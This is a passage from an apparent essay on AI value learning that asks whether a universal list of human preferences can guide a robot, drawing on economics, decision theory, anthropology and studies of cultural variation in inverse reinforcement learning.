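
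The restaurant example shows how this works. Suppose a robot has just met a diner and knows only what share p of the town chooses from some group of restaurants. If that group makes up a share q of all the restaurants, then compared with treating all eight as equally likely, the robot gains on average:

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)) bits

The gain is zero for "food", 0.12 bits for "spicy", 0.08 for "Indian" and 0.03 for the biryani. Knowing that a particular diner wants the biryani gives the robot three bits, but knowing only that a fifth of the town wants it gives the robot almost no information about a stranger. The most useful item, "spicy", has an intermediate level of detail, and even it provides far less information than asking the diner where he wants to go. Different invented shares would give different numbers, but an item that every available option satisfies for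 everyone always provides zero.

The claim that a prior must predict choices is a little too strict. A list that fixes the sign of each weight rules out a man who hates food, rest and company but is so bad at avoiding them that he behaves exactly like an ordinary man. Ruling out this possibility doesn't improve the robot's predictions, but it greatly changes what the robot does for him.

There is good evidence that broad, shared values leave many choices open. In 1973 the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson observed seminary students who came across a man lying in their path on the way to give a talk. About 10% of the students who were in a hurry helped him, compared with 63% of those with time to spare. Presumably nearly all of them valued helping people. However, the students in a hurry also had an audience waiting, and a list with both "helping" and "keeping commitments" might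 have predicted the difference if the learner knew how much weight to give each. The experiment therefore shows that one coarse item predicts little, but not that a whole list does. Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett are more pessimistic about prediction in general, estimating that a person's traits or past behaviour correlate with what he does in a new situation at no more than about 0.3, which corresponds to 9% of the variance.

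How much a coarse item predicts also depends on the options. "Food" is useless for choosing among eight restaurants because they all serve it. Suppose instead that a robot could put any of 1,024 objects on a plate, and people eat only eight of them. "Food" now provides seven of the ten bits needed to identify the object a person wants, and choosing among the eight takes the other three. People's behaviour offers little evidence of such preferences because nobody serves them inedible objects. A universal list could therefore be most useful for an AI system that considers options no person would think of. Almost everyone wants to avoid sudden injury and the death of the people they love, so including those two items would make a robot safer, even though they would not help it cook better.

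The claim that detailed preferences are not universal has exceptions too. Everyone needs air that is roughly a fifth oxygen, which rules out most gas mixtures a machine could pump into a room. Human biology fixes that detail, but it fixes much less about what people eat, wear or worship, and a household robot would most need a prior for those choices.

The argument is therefore fairly strong for everyday choices and weak for disasters. It also applies only to a list in which every item must hold for everybody. A prior can instead record how common each preference is at several levels of detail, with one level for what all humans share and others for what a culture or a person adds.

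### Shared tastes and different circumstances

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes"), the economists Stigler and Becker (1977) make the more ambitious reply that coarse, universal preferences can predict a great deal. They propose that we should no more argue about tastes than about the Rocky Mountains, because both will still be there next year and are "the same to all men". People usually take the Latin phrase to mean instead that tastes differ and that argument can't change them.

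In their theory, the things people ultimately want are "commodities" that no shop sells. Households produce them from the goods they buy, their own time and their skills. Becker's examples elsewhere include health, prestige, sensual pleasure, benevolence and envy. In symbols:

U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs)

Each Z is a commodity, and each f is a production function that gives the amount of the commodity a household gets from its inputs. U is the same for everyone. People behave differently because they have different incomes and because the same commodity costs some households more to produce than others.

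Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The more good music people hear, the more of it they tend to want, which the economist Alfred Marshall had treated as a change in taste. Stigler and Becker argue that listening builds skill, which makes appreciation cheaper. Suppose a trained listener and a novice both value an hour at $20, and the trained listener gets two units of appreciation out of an hour while the novice gets half a unit. A unit then costs the trained listener $10 and the novice $40. (The novice's true cost is somewhat lower, because listening now will save her time later.) As the novice gains experience, her cost per unit falls and she consumes more appreciation, though her utility function has not changed.

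Stigler and Becker explain tradition in a similar way. Following a habit often takes less time and information than making a fresh decision. Older people have also spent years acquiring skills that suit the world as it was. When conditions change permanently, the young adapt more than the old because they have more years in which to benefit from new skills, even if both have the same preferences. In their theory, fashion produces social distinction, which is scarce, so one person's gain tends to be another's loss. They therefore expect people in rich countries to pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are the same.

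If they are right, the robot needs only a short list of preferences and can work out the detailed ones from prices, incomes and skills. The friend who wants Indian food and the friend who wants Italian both want pleasure from eating, but the first has eaten chillies since childhood and gets more pleasure from them.

An obvious objection is that this only moves the differences between people from U into f. Stigler and Becker partly concede this in their conclusion, where they say they translated unstable tastes into variables in the production functions. Before publication, the editor of the *American Economic Review* teased them by proposing the subtitle "There's no arguing over differences in the household production functions," in a letter quoted by Freedman (2016). The editor also complained that the sections on addiction, habits and fads did not seem to yield any hypotheses that evidence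 could refute, but praised the section on advertising. These comments were about a draft, so they may not apply to the published article.

The objection is serious for a value learner because choices depend only on U and f together. With no limits on f, a list with a single item, "satisfaction", could explain every choice. Each person's f would turn his purchases into whatever amount of satisfaction his choices imply. Everyone would then have the same taste, but the robot would still have to learn from scratch what satisfies each person.

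Stigler and Becker limit f by making it depend on things an observer can often measure, such as wages and education. Their theory improves on one of changing tastes because it requires every change in behaviour to come through prices or incomes, and so to obey the ordinary laws of demand. For example, they predict that a tax will reduce addicts' use of a good only slightly if past use makes the pleasure harder to produce, which they call a harmful addiction, and much more if past use makes it easier.

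Whether this helps the robot depends on the commodity. If the man wants to be healthy, the robot can learn from medical research how salt affects him, without watching him eat. Prestige is harder, because jewellery, large cars, expensive furs, elaborate parties and a respected occupation can all produce it, and which of them works best depends on the neighbours. Religious duty is harder still. Two men with the same income who shop at the same market may differ over pork because only one is observant. Stigler and Becker raise a version of this problem in their footnotes. A colleague had argued that few Jews farm because people who have often been forced to flee invest in skills they can take with them. Stigler and Becker note that someone might then ask why they are Jews, and not Christians or Muslims.

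Stigler and Becker treat the claim that everyone has the same tastes as an assumption to be judged by its results, not as something they have proved. It appeals to economists mainly because it keeps them looking for a price or an income that explains the behaviour. A robot that has to serve dinner tonight must act before it finds such an explanation. It will serve pork to a man who doesn't eat it if it assumes that his tastes are the same as everyone else's.

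### How finely outcomes can be divided

At the other extreme, the robot could describe preferences in as much detail as it needs to explain each choice. The philosopher John Broome showed the problem with this in 1991, using an example that Filipović (2024) retells in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. A man called Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because refusing the mountains to stay at home would be cowardly.

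These preferences are circular, so they violate transitivity, the rule that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. No reward function over the three options can fit them, because staying at home would have to score higher than itself. But Maurice seems reasonable, and the circle disappears if we count staying at home as two outcomes. He ranks staying at home without cowardice first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home as a coward last.

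*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses an example by the economist Amartya Sen that is closer to the case of the last portion of stew. A guest chooses one of two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but when offered a big apple and a small one, he politely takes the small one. His choices would be inconsistent under a learner's model if its only features were the kind and size of the fruit, but not if it also had a feature for politeness.

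The problem with splitting outcomes is that it removes every circular preference, including foolish ones. Filipović describes an investor called Herb who wants only the highest return, yet prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" count as different outcomes, Herb's preferences are consistent.

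The eight restaurants form 28 pairs, so there are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to choose one restaurant from every pair. Only 8! = 40,320 of these patterns, about one in 6,700, fit a ranking of the restaurants. A learner that assumes the diner has such a ranking can therefore infer a good deal about choices it hasn't observed. If it instead treats a restaurant as a different outcome depending on which restaurant it is paired with, there are 56 outcomes, each of which appears in only one pair. All 268 million patterns then fit some ranking of the outcomes, so even after observing the diner's choices from 27 pairs, the learner has no basis for predicting his choice from the last.

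Broome's remedy is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would count as such a difference, but the name of the other share on offer would not. This limits how finely outcomes can be described, but it requires a judgment about what people can reasonably care about, which the learner can't get from their choices. Broome thinks this refutes the view, inspired by David Hume, that any preferences are rational as long as they are consistent with each other.

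Mamou disagrees. He argues that decision theory starts from a description that already includes everything the person considers relevant, so nobody can make an irrational pattern rational by adding details afterwards. In his view, a separate theory has to judge whether the description is a good one. Filipović answers that Herb does consider it relevant which shares appear together, so this rule excludes almost nothing. Filipović would rather leave the outcomes undivided and accept that rationality does not require transitivity in every domain.

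Mamou's division of labour may suit a decision theorist, who can ask Maurice to describe his own options, but a value learner has to produce the description itself. Filipović also points out that any rule for dividing outcomes will depend on context. Cowardice is a good reason to split "staying at home" into two outcomes partly because Maurice's culture regards cowardice as a fault and refusing to climb a mountain as cowardly. The robot would need to know this to decide how many outcomes there are.

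### Whether there is a correct grain size

All this assumes that people have preferences at some level of detail and that the learner's task is to find that level. Alexey Turchin, who writes about AI safety, doubts this. He compares human values to a mountain with several summits, which we can count as one, two or three mountains depending on the resolution of our map. In *Literature Review*, Turchin and Denkenberger compare what 22 AI safety researchers had written about the nature of human values by early 2019. The simplest theories include only one desire, to maximise pleasure, or two drives, survival and reproduction. The most complex associate a reward with every concept a person has. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that human values are hard to define because so many theories are well supported, and that the field needs a theory for choosing among them.

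They raise the same problem about Sarma and Hay's list. They like the idea of a prior that designers could learn from non-human animals, but ask why it should come from mammals rather than apes or vertebrates. A list for all vertebrates would cover more species and presumably contain less information about people.

Turchin argues that whichever theory the designers choose, they could build an AI system that learns "human values" as that theory defines them. The system might work as intended and the theory might be consistent, but a rival theory could be just as consistent. This is a good reason not to treat consistency as evidence for a theory, though some theories may still be better than others. Two theories can also describe the same preferences at different levels of detail, just as one map can show a mountain and another its three summits. Both maps can be accurate, and anyone with the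 detailed map can draw the simpler one. Two theories conflict only if they imply different things about the same choice, and then observation may favour one of them.

Stuart Armstrong, by contrast, wants a model of human values that is neither too abstract nor too narrow and that is adequate to avoid disaster, according to Turchin and Denkenberger. In their summary of his research agenda, a value learner should identify a person's preferences, combine them into a utility function and check that the result is not terribly wrong. When Turchin objected that different theories of the mind would lead to different results, Armstrong agreed that they might, but asked whether any of those results would be dramatically wrong. On this view, many levels of detail may be acceptable, and designers need only one of them.

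Turchin challenges Armstrong with the example of tea and coffee. Turchin says he has no preference between them until someone asks. He then imagines something like a large coffee and a small tea and chooses between those, and what he imagines depends on how they ask. Turchin complains that the agenda has therefore moved the complexity from values to mental models, much as critics of Stigler and Becker complain that the two economists moved it into production functions. Armstrong replies that other preferences could settle the matter, such as Turchin's tastes, his general liking for pleasure, or his views about how to handle future choices.

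This works when the coarser preferences favour one option. If they don't, it may not matter much which drink he gets. Cases where two models both look acceptable but disagree about something important are harder, because the final check is also specified at some level of detail and may be too coarse to catch the difference. For example, a check that the family has enough to eat would pass a robot that served them pork every night, even if they objected to eating pork.

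A commenter on the agenda goes further than Turchin, arguing that people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only in a coarse-grained model of them. On this view, once the designers have specified the model and the learning procedure, the AI system has no separate "actual preferences" to check its results against. The best it can do is model people as they want to be modelled. Armstrong largely accepts this and says it is one reason he writes of "synthesising" a utility function rather than learning one.

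The comment is right that designers have to choose a level of detail, but that doesn't make every choice equally good. A gas has a temperature only when its molecules are described in coarse terms, yet a thermometer can still be wrong. Similarly, a model in which the man dislikes the sauce makes worse predictions than one in which he avoids pork. Asking people how they want others to model them would provide further evidence, although the robot would already need some model of a person to interpret the answer.

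Three contributors to an online forum suggest using known human mistakes to find the right level of detail. They describe their text as working notes, so the method is an untested sketch. A description that is too abstract might say that people care only about money. One that is too concrete might say that a man wants to raise his left arm by two centimetres on a particular date in a particular place. If descriptions are that concrete, every action has its own reason and nobody ever makes a mistake. People do make mistakes, so a learner that finds none must be describing preferences in too much detail.

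Their main example is scope neglect, the tendency to give about as much to save a few birds as to save a great many. This is a mistake if people want to save as many birds as possible, but not if they want the pleasure of having saved some birds at the lowest cost. The second description fits people's behaviour better, but the contributors prefer the first because people generally regard scope neglect as an error. They compare values to a software specification and the brain to a program that implements it, so any difference between the two is a bug in the program.

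The procedure requires a list of known inconsistencies and a learner that can describe preferences at any level from fully abstract to fully concrete. One search starts at the abstract end and makes the descriptions more concrete until the learned preferences show every inconsistency on the list. Another starts at the concrete end and makes them more abstract until the same inconsistencies appear. The right level should lie between the two results. How to distinguish real inconsistencies from chance variation, as when someone hugs a friend one day but not another, remains an open question.

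The proposal at least uses evidence that designers already have, since psychologists have studied many biases in detail. But the list of mistakes is itself fixed, and someone has to decide what belongs on it. If the list includes circular preferences, the learner will keep "staying at home" as a single outcome and conclude that Maurice is confused. Otherwise, it may treat Fiat shares as two different outcomes and conclude that Herb is sensible. Scope neglect is an easy case because most people who notice it in themselves agree that they made a mistake. Maurice would not agree that he made one, and whether his friends would side with him depends on what they think of someone who turns down a mountaineering trip.

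## Cultural variation and symbolic meaning

The cowardice in Maurice's refusal is an example of symbolic content, which is what an object or act means to people in a culture, as distinct from its physical effects. Nobody could detect the cowardice by measuring the mountain or his pulse. Symbolic content creates a problem for fixed lists that is separate from how detailed they are.

### Causing and counting as

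Lowering a body into the ground in silence shows respect only because the mourners accept it as a way of doing so. An antibiotic, by contrast, restores health by killing bacteria, whatever the patient and his neighbours believe. The philosopher John Searle describes cases like the burial with the formula "X counts as Y in context C", where the context includes what people believe and accept.

The difference affects what a robot can substitute. It can replace a drug that has run out with another that has the same active ingredient, but it can't replace a sick priest with an actor who recites the same words. A vitamin would also still work if the robot added it to the man's dinner without telling anyone, although he might object. But if the robot secretly put the last portion of stew aside for the guest, the guest would get the food without the man having shown any courtesy.

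Many acts have both effects and symbolic meaning. A man who refuses pork stew avoids some salt and also keeps his religion's law. A funeral has the effect of comforting the mourners, but it comforts them because they regard it as a proper farewell.

A learner that models preferences as a weighted sum of features can calculate "grams of salt" from the dish alone, but calculating "respect" requires both the act and the community in which someone performs it.

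### Respect for the dead

The Greek historian Herodotus tells a story about the Persian king Darius, who asked some Greeks at his court how much money they would want for eating their dead fathers. They said no sum would be enough. Darius then asked the Callatiae, an Indian people who ate their dead parents, how much they would want for burning them, as the Greeks did. They cried out and begged him not to mention such a thing.

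Herodotus may have been misinformed about the Callatiae, but a similar clash is better documented. The Wari' of the Brazilian Amazon ate their dead until the 1960s, when missionaries and officials made them stop. According to the anthropologist Beth Conklin, they did so out of compassion and found it painful to leave someone they loved in the cold ground.

Suppose a robot has to arrange a funeral, and its list says only that people want respect for the dead. This is true of both the Greeks and the Callatiae, but it doesn't specify whether to cremate the body. If the robot tosses a coin, it has a 50% chance of making the wrong choice, which would horrify the mourners. If it has learned what respect looks like from Greek funerals, it will confidently choose cremation at every Callatian funeral, where cremation is an offense to the dead.

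Replacing "respect" with physical features doesn't help. Suppose burning a dead parent is worth +1 to a Greek and −1 to a Callatian, while eating one is worth −1 to the Greek and +1 to the Callatian. With equal numbers of each people, both features have an average weight of zero. A robot that used these averages would act as if nobody minded what happens to the dead, although both groups had refused to adopt the other's custom at any price.

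The robot can also misread the behaviour it sees. A Greek funeral pyre destroys the body, so a robot that tracks only physical outcomes may infer that the family wants the body destroyed and suggest a faster method, such as acid. It would be treating the pyre as a means that anything with the same physical effect could replace.

The bare item is still useful. With it, the robot knows that funerals matter a great deal and that it should not sell the body or throw it away. If the robot is also somewhat uncertain about local custom, it has a strong reason to ask the family before doing anything.

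### Geertz's argument against universals

The anthropologist Clifford Geertz argued in *The Impact of the Concept of Culture on the Concept of Man* (1966) that supposed cultural universals in general have this weakness. He was criticising a research programme that began in the 1920s, in which anthropologists such as Clark Wissler, Bronislaw Malinowski and G. P. Murdock looked for customs common to all cultures and tried to connect each one to a fixed requirement of human life. For example, every society must replace its members, so every society has some form of family.

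Geertz requires such a universal to have real content, to be tied to a specific biological, psychological or social process, and to be more central to being human than the local differences it leaves out. He thinks the programme fails all three requirements.

The first failure is the most relevant to a fixed list. Geertz sees a logical conflict between calling religion universal and giving it much specific content. The Aztecs cut the hearts out of living victims, while the Zuni danced for rain. A definition that covers both, such as a people's most fundamental orientation to reality, conveys almost nothing about either. Belief in an afterlife becomes similarly vague when its definition has to fit Confucians, Calvinists and Zen Buddhists.

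The anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn tried to defend the idea of universal values by describing them more abstractly. The Zuni prize restraint and the Kwakiutl encourage people to show off, but Kluckhohn argued that both peoples show a universal value, which is to prize the norms of one's own culture. Geertz calls this "sheer evasion". It may be evasive as a description of humanity, but a robot could use it, since it implies that the robot should find out the local norms and expect people to care about them. The robot would have to learn nearly everything else from the people around it.

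On the second requirement, Geertz complains that researchers first separate culture, psychology and biology into independent levels and then struggle to reconnect them. They can match a custom to a need, such as curing procedures to health, but this doesn't explain how the need produces the custom. Sarma and Hay likewise don't explain how mammalian emotions give rise to adult values.

Geertz's third objection rests on his view that people are "incomplete or unfinished animals" who complete themselves through highly particular forms of culture, such as Javanese or Italian, upper-class or lower-class. If so, customs help form what people want, and a learner that ignored customs to find a shared set of wants would have an incomplete model of a person.

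The argument about content is weaker than Geertz makes it sound. Two practices can differ greatly and still have something in common. We can say without contradiction that the Greeks and the Callatiae both treat a parent's body as something other than rubbish. How much content is left once the differences are removed is an empirical question, and the answer varies by item. Geertz does not claim that nothing is ever left. He accepts that some generalisations about human beings hold, but denies that a kind of opinion poll of the world's cultures will find them.

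### Brown's catalogue and Shweder's compromise

In *Human Universals* (1991), Donald Brown compiled the sort of list that Geertz had attacked. It includes cooking, etiquette, death rituals, envy, food taboos, and facial expressions of anger, contempt and disgust. In *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (2004), he defines a universal as a feature found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, as far as anyone has examined the record, and says that researchers have identified hundreds.

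Many of these are the broad categories that Geertz complained about. "Death rituals" covers both the pyre and the meal, and "food taboos" doesn't specify pork. But a broad category can help a learner identify which explanations to consider. Designers who knew that food taboos occur everywhere would include them among a robot's possible explanations for someone refusing stew, so the robot would not give the true explanation a probability of zero.

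Other entries are more specific. If disgust looks the same on every face, a robot that serves the wrong dish can recognise its mistake from the person's expression in any country. However, Barrett and other critics of basic emotions doubt that facial expressions show emotions so reliably.

Brown (2000), in *Human universals and their implications*, also recognises statistical universals, which are much more common than chance would predict, and conditional universals, which hold wherever some condition is met. For instance, where a culture prefers one hand over the other, it prefers the right. Geertz's argument assumes that a universal must have the same content in every culture. A conditional universal can be specific and still have no exceptions, because it applies only to cultures that meet the condition. A learner can also use it to predict one custom after observing another.

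However, Brown's catalogue lists what people everywhere do, think and feel, which is not the same as what they want. Envy is on the list, for example, but few people want more of it. Brown also attributes some universals to ancient contact between peoples or to experiences that everyone has, so a feature on the list is not necessarily innate.

The cultural anthropologist Richard Shweder accepts universal values but not a uniform morality, a position he calls "universalism without the uniformity". He holds that there are many real goods, such as justice, loyalty, duty and protection from harm, but that they conflict and no society can fully honour them all. Each society therefore gives priority to some and develops its own way of putting them into practice.

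His research in the Indian town of Bhubaneswar included a case in which an eldest son has his hair cut and eats chicken the day after his father dies. Brahmans in the town considered this one of the most serious wrongs in the study, while Americans saw nothing wrong with it. Part of the explanation is a difference in belief. The Brahmans believed that relatives help the dead man's soul on its way by keeping to a restricted diet during mourning, so to them a son who eats chicken is failing his father when his father needs him.

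These Brahmans believe the rite has an effect, much as medicine does, as well as showing respect. An American who shared their belief might well condemn the son too, which supports the universalist view that one list of values can hold for everyone. Both groups may accept a duty to help one's father, and their different judgments of the son may follow from what they believe about souls.

A robot would still have to learn those beliefs, and it could not replace the diet with something it estimated to be more effective. Shweder's position therefore supports an unweighted list but also shows how much the list leaves out. Two societies could agree on every item and still disagree about which items have priority and which acts satisfy them.

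### One word, several standards

A large survey about AI suggests that people can disagree in this way about a single word. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analysed answers from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries, who each wrote two to five sentences about how an AI language model should behave. A researcher coded the answers using a list of values based on Schwartz's theory, scoring a value +1 if the person asked for it, −1 if they asked for its opposite, and 0 if the answer was mixed or unclear.

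Of the 1,500 people, 729 (49%) asked for truthfulness and nobody asked for the opposite. The next most popular category, which combined helpfulness, friendship and love, reached 23%. But the people who explained what they meant by truth described different standards. The right-hand column below applies each standard to a claim that most experts reject.

| What the respondents ask for | What the AI system would do with the claim |
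|---|---|
| All sides, so that users can decide | Present it alongside the experts' view |
| Reliable sources or expert consensus | Report that experts reject it |
| Science, peer review or fact-checking | Judge it by whether it has passed those checks |
| The truth even if it is unpopular | Refuse to leave it out because it offends people |

A system could combine some of these, but when expert consensus matches only one worldview, the system cannot both follow that consensus and give several worldviews equal weight, as one respondent wanted.

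Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale do not say how many people held each standard. Most of those who asked for truthfulness only used words such as "factual" or "accurate", and they may not have had a particular standard in mind. The study also does not show that the standards vary by culture, so it is better evidence of disagreement between individuals than between cultures. As evidence of cultural disagreement, they cite the Global AI Dialogues, in which people in several countries valued accessible AI in education. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean personalisation.

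A universalist can reply that the standards give the same verdict in most cases, and some of the study's data support this. The researchers checked 50 of the participants' conversations with AI models and found 12 answers that contained factual claims. Nine of these had at least one error, typically a slightly wrong number or an invented book title attributed to a real author. An invented book fails every standard in the table. The standards differ on contested subjects. In one conversation, a user dismissed correct answers about the safety of COVID vaccines as propaganda.

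People also disagreed about some values. Of the 229 who mentioned whether AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed views. Of the 162 who mentioned guardrails, which the researchers coded as "social order", 65% wanted them and 23% opposed them. A list that marked either value as wanted or unwanted by everyone would be wrong about many people.

These figures are approximate. Two people who coded the same tenth of the answers reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The answers averaged 40 words, so respondents may hold values that they didn't think to mention. The sample covers 75 countries, but Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale acknowledge that it contains few people from the Global South. The question also concerned how AI should behave, not how people want to live. Only five respondents asked for anything coded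 as "devout", but a religious person can want a robot to respect their religion without wanting the robot itself to be religious.

### Learning from one community's behaviour

If a list cannot specify what respect or fairness requires in a particular place, a learner could try to find out by watching the people who live there. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*. They compare the process to a child absorbing the norms of its culture.

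They recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each participant controlled a chef who earned points by delivering onion soup within 60 seconds. A second chef, controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions and sometimes called for help. The participant could leave an onion on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this left less time to make soup.

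The researchers predicted that Latino participants would share more than White participants because earlier research had described Latino Americans as more collectivist. In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the groups overlapped heavily. If scores followed a normal distribution, the reported effect size of 0.40 would mean that a randomly chosen Latino participant shared more than a randomly chosen White one about 61% of the time.

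The researchers then extracted 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it in a pot or on the bridge. Only 476 (about 16%) ended on the bridge. The researchers used these data to train one reward function for each group. Both functions assigned a high value to onions in the player's own pot, but the one trained on data from Latino participants assigned more value to an onion on the bridge and to the other chef having one. This difference persisted when the researchers put the trained agents in six new kitchens.

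The published version, *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025), adds a test that is less similar to the training task. An agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give one unit of money to a poorer agent. The researchers replaced "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource" by hand and kept the learned values. The agent trained on Latino participants donated more often than the one trained on White participants. However, nobody has checked whether Latino people would donate more than White people in that situation, so the test shows that the learned difference can carry over to a new task, but not that it carries over correctly.

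The experiment shows that IRL can detect a difference between groups, but it is weak evidence about culture. Race, gender, age and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, and Oliveira and colleagues report that the effect of gender was about twice that of cultural group. A robot that applied the group average to an individual would often be wrong. Experience within the game also affected sharing. Participants whom the computer had helped in the second round shared significantly more in the third, while the others did not.

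The researchers chose the features and gave every agent the same ones, so the experiment could not have found a difference between the groups in what sharing an onion means. This weakens the support a universalist could claim from the result, which fits an unweighted list because the same features served both groups and only their values differed.

Oliveira and colleagues mention a study that did find such a difference. Maasai men in East Africa behaved differently in the Trust Game, a standard experiment in which players send each other money, when the researcher described it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. The description changed what sending money meant to the players. A learner with features only for the amounts of money would represent both versions of the game identically, so it could not account for the change in behavior.

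### Taboos, norms and appetites

One value can require different acts in different places. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller raises another problem, which arises within a single person. He points out that standard utility theory makes no basic distinction between liking one flavour of jelly bean and a Muslim's taboo against pork. In that theory, both are preferences of a certain strength. The theory also does not distinguish well between a vegan who is worried about his health, one who objects to killing animals and one who is allergic to animal protein.

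Miller argues that appetites, norms and taboos are different types of value with different psychological mechanisms. An appetite such as hunger fades after a meal and returns later. A norm depends on what other people do and expect. A taboo rules out an act, and people who hold something sacred may be offended by an offer to buy it. The types also differ in how they change with age, how they pass between people, how much genes affect them and how much people exaggerate them in public. They also support different predictions, so knowing that a man is an observant Muslim helps a lot in predicting his diet but little in predicting his taste in films.

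One could conclude that such values do not fit on a single utility scale. Suppose eating pork lowers the man's utility by w units. If w is finite and each extra dollar is worth the same to him, some bribe will be large enough to get him to eat it. If w is infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of pork in a restaurant's broth outweighs every benefit of eating out, so he should never eat out. Neither case describes a man who refuses all bribes but does go to restaurants.

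But a single scale can describe him if there is a limit to how much he values money. Suppose w is 1,000 units and no amount of money is worth more than 500 units to him. He will refuse every bribe, but a one-in-a-million risk of eating pork lowers expected value by only 0.001 units, which is less than a good dinner is worth. Many Muslims and Jews also accept that a starving person may eat pork to survive, which fits if survival is worth more than 1,000 units. So the universalist can often keep a single scale by choosing a more suitable function.

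Miller's case is stronger as a claim about learning. If the man refuses a sauce, the robot can try it again next month. But if he refuses pork because of a taboo, the robot should expect him to refuse it for years, however it is prepared, and should suspect that his parents and children avoid it too. Two refusals that look the same therefore justify very different predictions, and a learner that records only the strength of the preference can't tell which to make. Miller argues more generally that people categorise things because it helps them learn and generalise, so an AI system should benefit from categories of values too.

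He considers the reply that a powerful enough system could discover the categories from a vast record of human behaviour. He suspects this is possible in principle, but asks how anyone would check that the system had got them right. A designer who never listed the categories might test the robot on food and films and miss a failure on religion.

The types themselves could also form a universal list. Brown's catalogue suggests that every society has food taboos and etiquette, even though the forbidden foods and the manners differ. A learner could start by assuming that the man has taboos, norms and appetites, and that each type behaves in a characteristic way, then learn from him what belongs to each. Such a list would still affect the robot's predictions despite being universal, but Miller offers it as a direction for research and has not tested whether it improves a learner.

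### What preferences leave out of values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related complaint about preferences in general, which they call "thin" concepts because a preference ranks one thing above another without including a reason. They call values such as health or humour "thick". "Respectful" is thick too, since someone who calls a funeral respectful approves of it and also implies something about how the mourners behaved.

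On their account, people usually construct their preferences from reasons and values when they have to choose, so a system that learns only the resulting preferences will have difficulty predicting new choices. It may have learned that the man prefers no stew to pork stew and still be unable to predict whether he would accept sweets made with pork gelatine.

The standard form of reward function adds up a score for each moment, which makes some reasons for acting hard to represent. It can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, for example, unless the designers include the promise in their description of the present. Similarly, a son who keeps to a mourning diet ten days after a parent's death eats the same food as a man who is trying to lose weight, but the son's diet is an act of mourning because of that death.

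Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, which they call evaluate, commensurate and decide. First, a separate procedure for each value judges the options. The man might favour the pork for its taste, object to it on religious grounds, and think it polite to accept whatever his host serves. Next, he combines these judgments, perhaps by excluding the dishes his religion forbids and ranking the rest by taste. If he can't compare two options, the model leaves them unranked. Finally, he acts on whatever ranking he has.

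This model gives the universalist a better reply than adding "respect" to a list of features. The item could be a procedure that takes an act and a community's customs and returns a judgment. The procedure would be the same for the Greeks and the Callatiae, and only the customs would differ. It would also explain why both were horrified, which a list of physical features could not do.

The procedure still needs a detailed account of the customs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may supply some of it, because models trained on human text seem to learn roughly how people use evaluative words. This is plausible for widely discussed customs, but less so for those of a small community whose funerals nobody has written about. Even a good general account would be incomplete, because a family may have its own idea of what its grandfather would have found respectful.

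### Preferences that change through interaction

A learner that picks up these details of people's preferences by living with them may also change those preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems help form the preferences they try to satisfy, so designers should pay attention to how people's preferences develop. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, goals that serve some further end, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values.

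In their mathematical sketch, the person's preferences are part of what the system's actions affect:

(xₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | xₜ, θₜ, bₜ, aₜ, mₜ)

Here x is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, b his beliefs, a the system's action, and m the way the system presents information and choices. At the next step, x, θ and b depend probabilistically on the current values of all five variables. In Bayesian IRL as Ramachandran and Amir first described it, θ would have no time subscript.

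This matters because a learner can create the preference it then learns. Suppose the man likes lamb and fish equally, at 5 points each, and each serving of a dish makes him like it 0.1 points more. The robot picks lamb at random on the first night and afterwards serves whichever dish he likes better. After 20 dinners he rates lamb at 7 and fish at 5. The robot's estimate of his preference is accurate, but he prefers lamb only because the robot kept serving it.

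The evidence that Kanwal and Tran cite is broad but mostly indirect. In an experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election consumed less news and became less polarised. Neither experiment measured whether people's basic values changed. Kanwal and Tran also cite research showing that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate rather than its death rate. Wording therefore affects answers, but the effect may not last. Studies also find that making a choice changes what people like, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain to begin with.

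Kanwal and Tran also give the universalist a reply, because they describe the top layer, abstract values, as relatively persistent across societies. Twenty lamb dinners may change what the man likes to eat without changing how much he cares about tradition. They report that the importance of values shifts between generations as economic conditions change, but this is compatible with a list that doesn't weight the values.

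The reply does not cover symbolic meaning, which can change while the abstract value stays the same. Leaving the last portion for a guest counts as courteous partly because the host chooses to give something up. If household robots always set a portion aside, guests may stop seeing it as a sign of anything, and hosts who still value courtesy will need another way to show it.

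## Lists drawn from people's judgments of AI output

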